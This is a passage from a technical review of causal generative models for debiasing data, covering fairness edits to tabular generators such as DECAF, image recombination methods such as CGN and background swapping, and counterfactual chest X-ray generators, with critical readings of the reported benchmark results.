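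They also report that the cuts hardly change how closely the generated tables match the real ones. But their measure averages over all pairs of columns, and in a table with 11 columns only 10 of the 55 pairs include the outcome. The average can therefore stay almost the same even when a cut removes most of the information that predicts income.

Stronger privacy did not make removing edges less effective. But in 168 of 360 runs, one way of making DECAF private produced tables in which every row had the same outcome. A causal diffusion model with the same privacy method never did this, so the cause was the combination of privacy noise with DECAF's type of GAN.

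### Why surrogate values force a network to extrapolate

A column's generator learns from the combinations of parent values in real records. After a cut, it may receive combinations that never occurred in those records. In the Adult data, "husband" in the relationship column almost always appears with "male". If the direct cut draws "female" as the surrogate sex for a husband, the income generator has to produce an income for a combination that is rare in its training data. The parity cut replaces several parents at once with independent draws, which creates many more such combinations.

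In the three-variable example, suppose B has no noise, so B always equals A. The rules Y = B + 2A, Y = 3B and Y = 3A then fit the training data equally well, and the network could learn any of them. After the direct cut, the gap would be 1 under the first rule, 3 under the second and 0 under the third. Without overlap between the values of A and B, the data can't determine what the cut will do.

Marginals-based generators avoid this problem because they exclude the forbidden pairs before fitting the model. Golob and colleagues found that, under the conditional cut, each removed link reduced the gap by about 0.03 in both types of graph. Each removed link also lowered AUC by 0.033 for the GANs and diffusion models, but by only 0.014 for the marginals-based generators. They attribute the difference to extrapolation. That is plausible, but the generators also differ in their graphs and training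 methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Excluding a link before training also has a drawback, because other columns can take over part of the influence that the user wanted to remove. In the example with noise, a generator fitted without A → Y would learn a slope of 1.4 for B, just as the predictor did when column A was missing.

### Correcting the classifier instead

A user can also correct the bias after receiving the table. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested eight standard corrections on private synthetic data. Reweighing gives each record a weight based on its group and label, much like the weights for the X-ray table. Equalised-odds post-processing keeps the trained classifier but changes some of its answers at random. The probabilities of a change are set for each group so that both groups have the same rates of true and false positives. These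 two methods and reject-option classification, which changes only uncertain predictions, were the most reliable in the benchmark.

Golob and colleagues added their cuts to this benchmark, using one marginals-based generator, MST. The table shows the parity gap at two privacy levels; a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

| Correction | Adult, ε = 1 | Adult, ε = 10 | COMPAS, ε = 1 | COMPAS, ε = 10 |
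|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| Reweighing | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.132 | 0.093 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Direct cut | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Conditional cut | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.111 | 0.155 |
| Parity cut | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.148 |

On Adult, the parity cut and equalised-odds post-processing do about equally well. On COMPAS, post-processing leaves a much smaller gap than the parity cut. In three of the four columns, reweighing increases the gap and does worse than the parity cut. This conflicts with the steadier improvements that Angelozzi and Arcolezi found, but they mainly used a different generator, and they ran 20 random seeds, compared with five here.

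These classifiers were at best within a percentage point of the accuracy achieved by always giving the most common answer, so comparing them can't establish which method best preserves useful predictions. Post-processing also had an advantage, because the benchmark's main protocol tunes it on real records that the generator never receives.

Golob and colleagues argue that removing edges has a practical benefit even where post-processing leaves a smaller gap. A publisher can't make users apply a correction, but can release a table with the unfair influence already removed. This is also the main motive behind DECAF. It's a good reason to edit the data, provided the table keeps enough information to be useful.

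### Using the graph as a check on a language model

A causal graph can also test generated records without controlling how they are made. In *FAIRCAUSESYN*, Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025) gave a language model examples from a data set of 299 heart-failure patients and revised the prompts until the generated records met their fairness and quality limits. They used a graph to split the difference in mortality between the sexes into a direct effect, an indirect effect through clinical measurements, and a spurious part related to age.

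Nagesh and colleagues report that training on the generated records reduced bias by 70%. The 70% refers to the direct effect of sex on predicted mortality, which was −0.0070 with real training data and −0.0020 ± 0.0030 with generated data, a difference of half a percentage point. Both figures come from a prediction method designed to be fair. With an ordinary random forest, the direct effect was larger in magnitude after training on the generated records (−0.0287) than on the real ones (0.0060). Nagesh and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so these predictors could look fair only because they predict mortality poorly.

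## Recombining shape, texture and background in images

Unlike DECAF, an image generator has to separate its variables before it can change one of them. To move a cow from a meadow to a beach, for example, it must first separate the cow from the grass. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) introduced a generator that draws an object's shape, its texture and the background separately. It can combine the shape of an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry and the background of a diving scene. Sauer and Geiger then trained classifiers on such images so that texture and background would no longer predict the object's class.

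### Three generators and a fixed rule

The counterfactual generative network (CGN) is a structural causal model with four equations:

$$M := f_{\text{shape}}(Y_1,U_1),\qquad F := f_{\text{texture}}(Y_2,U_2),\qquad B := f_{\text{background}}(Y_3,U_3)$$

$$X := M\odot F+(1-M)\odot B$$

Each Y is a class label, each U is random noise, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The picture X shows the texture F where the mask is 1 and the background B where it is 0. A value of 0.5 at the object's edge mixes the two equally. Neural networks compute M, F and B, while the rule that combines them is fixed.

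During training, all three networks receive the same label and noise, because an ostrich in an ordinary picture has an ostrich's plumage and surroundings. For new pictures, each network receives its own random label, which breaks the correlation between object and background in the same way as DECAF's random stand-ins. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a billion combinations of labels are possible. No step recovers the noise behind a real photograph, so the new pictures are samples under an intervention, although Sauer and Geiger call them counterfactual images.

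Sauer and Geiger assumed this graph and did not infer it from data. The equations also don't guarantee that the parts stay separate. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the texture network can draw the whole picture by itself. For photographs, four losses discourage this:

- The reconstruction loss compares the combined picture with one that BigGAN, an existing image generator, produces from the same label and noise.
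- The shape loss penalises mask values between 0 and 1, and masks that cover less than 10% or more than 90% of the picture.
- The texture loss takes 36 small patches from inside the object, arranges them in a grid and penalises textures that don't resemble it. The grid keeps details such as an eye but loses the object's outline.
- The background loss runs U2-Net, a network that marks the most prominent object in a picture, on the background and penalises any object it detects.

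Sauer and Geiger switched off one loss at a time and measured the Inception score, which is high when generated pictures are varied and easy to recognise. BigGAN scored 202.9 and the full CGN 130.2. Without the texture loss, CGN scored 198.4, but the mask averaged 0.9, so the texture network produced almost the whole picture. Separating the parts therefore makes the pictures less realistic. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues found similar scores in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"* (2022), but their mask averaged only 0.4 without the texture loss. Their textures still contained some background, which supports the claim that the loss is necessary.

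The causal graph determines which parts of an image to recombine, but much of the ability to separate them comes from pretrained networks. U2-Net, the segmentation network that does most of the separating, was trained to mark prominent objects using 10,553 pictures. All three of CGN's networks for photographs start as copies of BigGAN, which can already generate objects on realistic backgrounds. CGN's own training used no real photographs, and Sauer and Geiger describe powerful pretrained models as key to good results on ImageNet.

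### Digits whose colours stop matching

The tests on handwritten digits use no pretrained networks. To keep shape out of the texture, an extra layer cuts the texture network's output into patches and shuffles them. In the training pictures of one data set, each digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour. In another, the background colour also matches the digit. In the third, called Wildlife, striped and veined textures replace the colours. The test pictures have random colours or textures, so only the shape indicates the digit, and random guessing is right 10% of the time.

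Bagad and colleagues repeated these tests, as did Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| Training data | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original plus pictures from an ordinary GAN | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| CGN, as published | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
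| Bagad and colleagues, CGN pictures only | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Bagad and colleagues, CGN plus original pictures | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Ankit and colleagues, published generator plus original pictures | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Ankit and colleagues, retrained generator plus original pictures | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |

The ordinary GAN barely helps because it reproduces the correlation between digit and colour, whereas CGN's images contain combinations that never occurred in the training data.

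It is unclear whether to train on the original pictures as well as the generated ones. The CGN paper seems to describe using both, but Bagad and colleagues found that the published code used only the generated ones. If the two kinds were equally common, colour would still match the digit in 55% of the pictures (all of the originals and a tenth of the others), so a network could still rely on colour. That may explain the drop to 62.8% on Wildlife. But Bagad and colleagues ran most experiments only once, and Ankit and colleagues, using the published generator, did slightly better when they included the originals (88.4% against 85.1%).

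The generator is a weaker point. When Ankit and colleagues trained their own generator with the published settings, the coloured digits lost their shape. A classifier trained only on those images scored 43.9%, not much better than the 35.9% scored by one trained on the original data. They suspect that the published results came from different settings. Bagad and colleagues also saw masks collapse during training.

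Sauer and Geiger compared CGN with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which favours relations that hold equally well in several environments. IRM scored 11.3% on Wildlife with two environments but 76.8% with five. Much of CGN's advantage therefore disappears when more varied data are available. They did not compare CGN with the obvious alternative, recolouring the digits at random with an ordinary image program.

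### Photographs on random backgrounds

For photographs, Sauer and Geiger trained one network with three outputs, which predict the labels given to the shape, the texture and the background. The final answer averages the three. Half the images in each training batch were real and half were generated. The test images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 21% for an ordinary network, 55% for CGN's shape output and 17% for its texture output. The training therefore controls which part of the image each output uses, but overall accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

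*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced a test of how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. The test groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and replaces each background with one from the same class or one chosen at random. The background gap is the difference in a classifier's accuracy between the two versions. The table shows Sauer and Geiger's results.

| Training data | Unaltered photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Gap |
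|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet plus CGN pictures | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Photographs with random backgrounds only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

CGN reduces the gap by 4.0 points. Accuracy rises by 1.2 points on random backgrounds and falls by 2.8 points on same-class backgrounds, so 70% of that reduction comes from doing worse when the background is helpful. Some fall is expected when a network stops using a helpful clue, but a user whose pictures have misleading backgrounds gains only 1.2 points. The network in the last row has almost no gap, but it is less accurate on random backgrounds than the one with ordinary training, perhaps because its training set was smaller.

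Neither replication settles whether the 1.2 points are real. Both used a reduced ImageNet with about 35,000 training pictures. Bagad and colleagues got 73.2% on same-class backgrounds and 68.3% on random ones, but they didn't train a network on the reduced data without CGN for comparison. Ankit and colleagues did, and accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 7.7% to 12.4% when they added CGN's pictures. Guessing among nine classes would score 11%, so something had probably gone wrong in training or testing. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell from 73.1% to 11.4%.

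### Cutting and pasting real photographs

With a segmentation network, one can cut a real object out of its photograph and change its background without using the three generators. Like CGN, this method makes the causal assumption that the background does not determine the label.

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tried an even cruder method on the nine-class test. They kept the object and shuffled the pixels around it. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.1% on random backgrounds, from 71.0% to 73.8% on same-class ones and from 82.0% to 83.5% on unaltered photographs. They also tried a more elaborate method, in which a GAN painted over the object and the network was trained not to assign the object's class to what remained. This reached only 53.3% on random backgrounds and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs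 to 80.5%. The gains from shuffling show that a network can rely less on backgrounds without losing accuracy on other images. It is unclear whether shuffling beats CGN, because these networks were trained on about 45,000 photographs, far fewer than Sauer and Geiger's, and had more room to improve.

Pasting objects carelessly onto new backgrounds can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on ImageNet and got 79.1% accuracy without pasting, but 31.3% when they pasted objects onto other photographs. A picture labelled "cow" might still contain a dog from the background photograph. Varying the size of the pasted objects raised accuracy to 43.0%, and painting over the original object before pasting the new one raised it to 68.7%. Mixing in unaltered photographs brought it to 81.2%, and minor refinements to 81.4%. With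 ResNet-50, the type of network in Sauer and Geiger's test, the full method raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 78.8%, whereas CGN had lowered it by about two points.

The new combinations don't have to be plausible. On a smaller version of ImageNet, one of the networks tested scored 69.9% when each object kept its own background, 75.5% with backgrounds from the same class and 77.5% with backgrounds from any class. Pasting objects onto random backgrounds leaves the overall mix of objects and of backgrounds unchanged and removes only the link between them.

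Generating the backgrounds from text prompts would change that mix. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) warns that such backgrounds can also contain unwanted objects. Nauen and colleagues compared their method, *ForAug*, with AGA, which pastes real objects onto backgrounds from a diffusion model. On ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 scored 91.7% with *ForAug* and 89.8% with AGA. Preparing the data on a high-end graphics processor took 2.5 hours for *ForAug* and 99.8 hours for AGA.

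In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested pasting where reweighting is impossible by removing every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds training data. Their method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small network to locate the bird, using 287 pictures with the bird roughly marked by hand. The method then cuts out each bird, fills the hole, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The table shows accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

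| Method | Rare groups in the training data | Rare groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| DFR (last layer retrained on balanced data) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Method of Chang and colleagues, with exact outlines of the birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92% | 92.2% |

Filling the hole with the photograph's average colour instead of a GAN's output lowered the score by only about two percentage points. However, the Waterbirds images also consist of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the test closely matches the method. Chang and colleagues left random pasting out of their own comparison for this reason.

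CLIP, a large pretrained model from 2021, sometimes did better than any of these methods on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs in different landscapes. Without further training, it scored 79.9% in the worst group of one of the hardest tests, compared with 64.3% for AutoBackSwap. Roder and Schweighofer think CLIP did well because dog pictures are so common in its training data. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was only 31.5%.

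### Changing viewpoint, thickness or hair colour

Cutting and pasting can't change the angle of the camera or the colour of someone's hair. Sauer and Geiger also note that CGN's division of an image into object and background fails for scenes with several objects and for medical images.

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) presents GenInt, a method that needs no such division. BigGAN's internal numbers vary along a few main directions, some of which correspond to viewpoint or background. GenInt picks a class, samples random noise and moves the internal numbers a random distance along these directions before BigGAN generates the picture. The distance doesn't depend on the class, so the changes are independent of the label. One version also transfers the style of these pictures to real photographs.

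The main test was ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The next table gives accuracy for a small and a large network, both also trained with the usual rotations and colour changes. Mixup blends pairs of training pictures and uses no causal graph.

| Training data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.4% | 37.4% |
| Plus ordinary BigGAN pictures | 23.7% | 36.4% |
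| Mixup | 24.1% | 38.6% |
| GenInt with style transfer | 27.0% | 39.4% |

Moving along the chosen directions clearly worked better than adding ordinary BigGAN pictures. But for the large network, GenInt was less than a point ahead of mixup, and the large network trained on ImageNet alone was a weak baseline because it had 40 fewer passes through the data than the others. GenInt did better on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, where it cut the small network's error score from 87.2 to 74.7. Ordinary BigGAN pictures reduced that score only to 86.5.

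The main directions may not match the real causal factors, because no labels identify them. On digits with misleading background colours, a classifier scored 8.3% after training on the original data, 11.3% with pictures from an ordinary autoencoder and 29.6% with steered ones. Steering weakened the link between digit and colour but left much of it in place.

*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses labels to specify which attribute to change. In photographs of celebrities, blond hair is common among women and rare among men. The paper's method, CONIC, trains a generator to turn pictures of dark-haired women into pictures of blond women, and then applies it to dark-haired men. This assumes that hair colour affects a picture in the same way for men and women. A second generator is trained to restore the original picture, which discourages unnecessary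 changes. Two pretrained networks add penalties if the hair stays the same or the person's apparent sex changes.

It also needs some exceptions to the correlation. To learn to turn other digits into a red 7, for instance, it needs examples of other digits in red. In the training data for the digit experiments, colours or textures matched the digit 95% of the time, and the digits 0 to 4 were always thin and 5 to 9 always thick. The test data had none of these links.

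| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
| IRM | 55.3% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 72.3% |
| CGN | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 69.3% |
| CONIC | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

CGN does far worse here than in its own tests. It has no separate mechanism for thickness or hair colour, so it can't vary them independently. CONIC's generator took under 3 minutes to train on the digits, compared with over 100 for CGN.

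The result for blond men is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier predicts hair colour and every test picture shows a blond man. A classifier that always answered "blond" would score 100%, and adding 10,000 generated pictures of blond men may just make that answer more common. Reddy and colleagues don't give the accuracy for dark-haired men, which would show whether this happened. They also add a loss that pulls examples of the same class together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generated pictures.

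Diffusion models produce better pictures, but they can reproduce the correlation that the edit is meant to remove. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fast earlier methods, including diffusion autoencoders, often change a person's apparent gender along with hair colour. It proposes DiDAE, a method designed to change one attribute at a time.

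*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to use such edits to correct a classifier. DiDAE edits a picture towards a different class, and a teacher judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label. The teacher, either a person or an automatic procedure, supplies the causal knowledge that Sauer and Geiger built into their graph. If the teacher mistakes a real feature for a spurious one, the classifier will learn to ignore the real one.

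## Chest X-rays: causal generation against simpler generation

Age, sex and illness each affect the whole of a chest X-ray, so the image can't be split into an object and a background, and a generator has to learn what each attribute changes. The generator may not also need a causal graph of how these attributes affect one another, because generators without one already help.

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained a diffusion model on 201,055 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection, using only the diagnosis as a label. They then trained a classifier for five conditions entirely on generated images and tested it on another collection, ChestX-ray14. Compared with a network trained on the real images, its average AUC was 5.2% higher in relative terms, and the gap in AUC between men and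 women was 44.6% smaller. The generator had no labels for sex, so deliberate rebalancing between men and women can't explain the smaller gap. They suspect that generated images are unusually typical examples of each condition, though their evidence comes from skin photographs.

Simple remedies did well in some of the tests. In microscope images of lymph nodes, generated images combined with random colour changes raised accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital by 48.5% relative to ordinary training, but by only 3.2% relative to colour changes alone. In skin photographs, however, generated images clearly beat oversampling, which repeats the rare cases. The X-ray experiment had no oversampling baseline.

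### Recovering what is particular to one patient

A causal generator can also edit an existing image by the steps of abduction, action and prediction. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, made this practical for images by using neural networks as the equations of a structural causal model. In their version, an encoder summarises the image x as a code z, and a decoder μ predicts each pixel from z and the image's parents in the graph, pa. If the parents change to pa′, the new image is

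$$x' = x + \big[\mu(z, pa') - \mu(z, pa)\big]$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 140, and the decoder predicts 130 for the patient as recorded and 150 for the same patient with an effusion. The difference of 10 between the actual value and the first prediction is the noise, like the 0.5 in the two-equation model. Adding it to the second prediction gives a new pixel value of 160. Keeping the noise preserves fine detail that the decoder alone would blur.

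Pawlowski and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are brighter. They made the strokes thicker and compared the results with the true counterfactuals, which are available because a program made the digits. The average pixel error was 41.6 for a model in which thickness and brightness had no effect on the image. It was 31.8 when both affected the image but not each other, because the digits grew thicker but no brighter. With the full graph, in which thickness also affected brightness, the error was 17.6.

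They also applied the method to brain scans. Raising a person's age in the model shrank the brain and enlarged its fluid-filled cavities. This is plausible, but there is no true counterfactual to compare it with. They suggest that a second scan of the same person some years later could provide an approximate check. The method requires the causal graph and a record of every variable in it, and assumes no hidden common causes. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews many later models, which also require the graph.

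### Three ways to change one attribute

Pawlowski and colleagues proposed using such images as extra training data but did not test the idea. Ibrahim and colleagues tested it in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (September 2026). They used the same type of image generator throughout, a multi-scale VAE, and varied only how changing one attribute affects the others.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' X-ray graph, arrows run from age to pleural effusion and from both to lung volume. Sex affects the image but has no link to the other attributes. Below, "frozen" and "associated" refer to what they call deterministic and undirected. Suppose we add an effusion to the X-ray of a healthy 40-year-old.

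| Condition | Lung volume | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: change one attribute and keep the rest | Stays the same | Stays at 40 |
| Associated: update every attribute linked to it | Falls | Tends to rise |
| Causal: update only its effects | Falls | Stays at 40 |

The frozen version adds fluid around a lung but doesn't show the lung compressed by it. The associated version also makes the patient older, because patients with an effusion are older on average (in CheXpert, 63.1 years against 58.7). It uses the same links as the causal version but ignores their direction, so comparing the two isolates the effect of using that direction.

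The comparison covers two ways of making images. One edits a real X-ray, as above. The other, called sampling, draws a new code at random to make an X-ray of a fictional patient. In the frozen version of sampling, the generator draws each attribute independently. In the associated version, it draws the attributes to fit one another. In the causal version, it draws effects to fit their causes, but doesn't draw causes to fit their effects.

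### Digits with the right graph and with a reversed one

Ibrahim and colleagues first used coloured digits, for which they knew the true process. They made four data sets with different graphs and trained all three versions on each. In one data set, the digit affects the background colour, and the background colour affects the stroke colour. The table shows how well the colours in the edited pictures fit the true process (a log-likelihood, so higher is better).

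| Edit | Correct result | Frozen | Associated | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the background colour | Stroke colour changes too | −2.61 | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Change the stroke colour | Background stays the same | −0.84 | −2.63 | −0.83 |

The frozen version fails when an edit should have effects, and the associated version fails when an edit should leave a cause unchanged. On each of the four graphs, the causal version was the best or not significantly worse than the best.

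They then reversed every arrow in one of the graphs and left the data unchanged. For each edit, the causal version now did only as well as the worse of the other two, because reversing the arrows makes it repeat the mistakes of both. When someone edits a cause, the model treats the real effects as causes and keeps them fixed. When someone edits an effect, it treats the real causes as effects and changes them.

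Reversing every arrow is an extreme error, and the experiment did not test milder ones, such as a single missing arrow. Ibrahim and colleagues still conclude that someone unsure of the graph may do better with the frozen or associated version.

### Breaking a link between sex and effusion

For the main experiment, they selected CheXpert images so that effusion was correlated with sex. At a bias of 0.9, 90% of the men are healthy and 90% of the women have an effusion, as in the table of 1,000 X-rays. At a bias of 0.5, effusion and sex are uncorrelated. They trained each generator on the biased images, then generated one image per real image with the proportions reversed, so that the combined set was balanced. They then trained an effusion classifier on the combined set and tested it on ordinary CheXpert images.

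They also varied the share of labels they kept, from 1% to 100%. The table gives the classifier's AUC in percent. The first five rows are averages over biases of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The last row covers all 21 settings, including a bias of 1 with complete labels.

| Labels available | No generated images | Sampled: frozen | Sampled: associated | Sampled: causal | Edited: frozen | Edited: associated | Edited: causal |
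|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| 20% | 81.7 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| 10% | 80.4 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 78.0 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| All settings | 78.9 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 |

Generated images help on average, and knowing which attributes are linked adds about 1.5 points to the frozen version. Knowing the direction of the links adds only 0.1 to 0.2 points more. Each result is an average of three runs, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

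With complete labels, the choice of version hardly matters. Ibrahim and colleagues think the links help when labels are scarce because age and lung volume then provide extra information about the missing labels. That would explain why the associated version does almost as well as the causal one, since a correlation is enough to guess a missing label.

Adding generated images made the result worse in seven of 126 cases, and five of these had complete labels. At a bias of 0.9, for example, causal sampling lowered the AUC from 85.1 to 83.5.

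Most of the gain more likely comes from the larger training set, made by a generator that can also learn from unlabelled images, than from removing the link between sex and effusion. Causal sampling raised the AUC by an average of 4.0 points over the five label levels at a bias of 0.5, where there is no link to remove, and by 3.1 points at 0.95, where the link is strong. The largest gain in the experiment, from 78.3 to 87.2, came at a bias of 0.5 with 1% of the labels. With complete labels, raising the bias from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the AUC from 91.4 to 81.8, and the best generated set brings it back only to 84.3, about a quarter of the loss.

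Ibrahim and colleagues mention reweighting and resampling as known remedies but report no results for either. At every bias below 1, all four combinations of sex and diagnosis occur, so reweighting could have balanced the same data with almost no extra work. The experiment therefore can't show that a generator is worth the added effort when labels are plentiful.

A generator would be most valuable at a bias of 1, where the training set has no images of ill men to give more weight to. The AUC still stayed near chance, at 50.3 without generated images, 51.8 with causal sampling and 52.7 with causal edits. The graph correctly has no arrow between sex and effusion, but that isn't enough, because every training image with an effusion shows a woman and the generator can't learn which features belong to the illness and which to the sex.

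### Realism against variety

Editing real X-rays works slightly better than sampling when all labels are available, with an average AUC of 87.0 against 86.7 for the three versions together. With 1% of the labels, sampling is better, at 80.2 against 78.2.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between realism and variety. Edited images look more real because each starts from a real X-ray. Their Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images as a group resemble real ones, was between 1.7 and 2.2, compared with 2.3 to 3.3 for sampled images. But an edit only modifies an existing labelled image, so editing a few labelled images produces little variety. Sampled images were more varied on several measures, especially when labels were scarce.

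Realism alone is a poor guide to usefulness. When Ibrahim and colleagues used 1% of the labels, causal sampling gave the best classifier, but the causal samples had the worst distance of all six sets, 3.3.

### A second hospital and the patients' ages

They also tested classifiers on MIMIC, a collection from Boston, after training them on biased CheXpert images with 10% of the labels. The age gap in the table is the difference in AUC between the best and worst of five age groups.

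| Added images | AUC on MIMIC | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.087 |
| Sampled, frozen | 0.892 | 0.055 |
| Sampled, associated | 0.890 | 0.070 |
| Sampled, causal | 0.892 | 0.052 |
| Edited, frozen | 0.891 | 0.062 |
| Edited, associated | 0.894 | 0.077 |
| Edited, causal | 0.897 | 0.067 |

Causal edits gave the best AUC, but frozen sampling, which needs no graph, achieved about four fifths of their gain. The gap between men and women was already small and shrank from 0.021 to about 0.019 or 0.020.

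Age was not rebalanced in this experiment. Because the associated version ignores the arrows in the causal graph, it makes the patient older when it adds an effusion and younger when it removes one. In edited CheXpert images, its apparent age was off by 9.7 years on average after a change of diagnosis, compared with 3.8 for the causal version and 3.5 for the frozen one. The associated version's generated set therefore exaggerates the link between age and illness while it removes the link between sex and illness. The frozen version avoids this error as well as the causal version does, because it leaves age unchanged.

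The smaller gaps at a second hospital are encouraging because *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that fairness gained by removing demographic shortcuts did not carry over to data from a different distribution. But the new result covers only one pair of datasets and one illness, which is too little to overturn that finding.

Editors that follow text prompts can make a mistake similar to the associated version's. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines an existing X-ray generator and image editor, without a causal graph or further training. Two radiologists found that it added the requested finding in 89–99% of images for six conditions. But it also enlarged the heart in 35–50% of images for most other requests, and in 92% when the request was for fluid in the lungs. An enlarged heart often accompanies such fluid, but adding an unrelated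 finding should not enlarge the heart.

Cooke and colleagues report that adding the edited images to the training data still raised AUC by 3–19% on two collections, and by 1–11% on outside collections for five of six findings. However, because each edit added a single finding, the new classifier learned to underestimate other findings when one was present. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings per edit to correct this, and using structural causal models to prevent unwanted changes to the images.

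### Adapting a pretrained generator and comparing it with resampling

Training a causal image generator from scratch takes many labelled images, which a single hospital may not have. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) instead adapt a generator already trained on a large collection of images. Their model, RadCF, turns random noise into an image step by step, and can run backwards to recover the noise behind a real X-ray. To adapt the original generator, they add inputs for age, sex, effusion and camera view, and train a small set of extra weights along with the part that compresses images.

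With 5% of the new collection, the adapted model changed the view in 99% of images, while a model trained from scratch on the same data did so in 68%. Illness was harder to edit, and RadCF changed the effusion status in only 32–47% of the images where it was supposed to, as measured by six public classifiers. An image generated as "ill" may therefore look healthy, which would add wrong labels to a training set.

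Xing and colleagues avoided this problem in their bias experiment by changing the view while keeping the diagnosis the same. Technicians usually X-ray patients standing, with the beam entering from the back, but they X-ray weaker patients lying down, with the beam entering from the front. The researchers selected training images so that effusion was more common in the standing view. At the strongest bias, 81% of the standing patients and 0.6% of those lying down had an effusion.

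They then changed only the view in the test images and counted how often a classifier changed its diagnosis. The rate rose from 11% with no added training bias to 47% with the strongest, so the edits reveal the shortcut. Xing and colleagues argue that ordinary test scores don't reveal it, because the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and the test images were biased too. But if the test images had been as biased as the most biased training images, a classifier that recognised only the view would have had an AUC of about 0.96. The actual scores were lower, so the test images probably had much less bias than the training images. If so, a fall in AUC towards 0.72 would also be a warning.

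A second experiment compared several ways to correct the bias, including resampling, which Ibrahim and colleagues left out. The table shows the results at the strongest bias.

| Training data | AUC on real images | Diagnoses that change with the view | AUC gap between views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 0.703 | 59.3% | 0.084 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 0.734 | 46.8% | 0.030 |
| Ordinary cropping, rotation and colour changes | 0.714 | 65.5% | 0.036 |
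| Images with the view changed by RadCF | 0.712 | 11.5% | 0.071 |

RadCF's images made the classifier far less sensitive to an edited view. But on real images, repeating the rare combinations gave a slightly higher AUC and a smaller gap between views. These differences are within the variation between runs, so RadCF showed no advantage on real X-rays.

The measure that favours RadCF depends on RadCF's own edits. Xing and colleagues used differently adapted versions of RadCF to make the training images and the test edits, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by matching one generator's quirks. But the versions are closely related and may share some errors. Some of the edits may also have changed the effusion, since a separate classifier recognised the original effusion status in 73% of images after a change of view, compared with 83% after a change of age.

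RadCF also doesn't completely separate the noise from the attributes. The recovered noise should contain no information about the view, but a simple classifier predicted the view from the noise recovered by one adapted version with an AUC of 0.967. This resembles the leak in CausalVAE, where information bypassed the graph through the noise.

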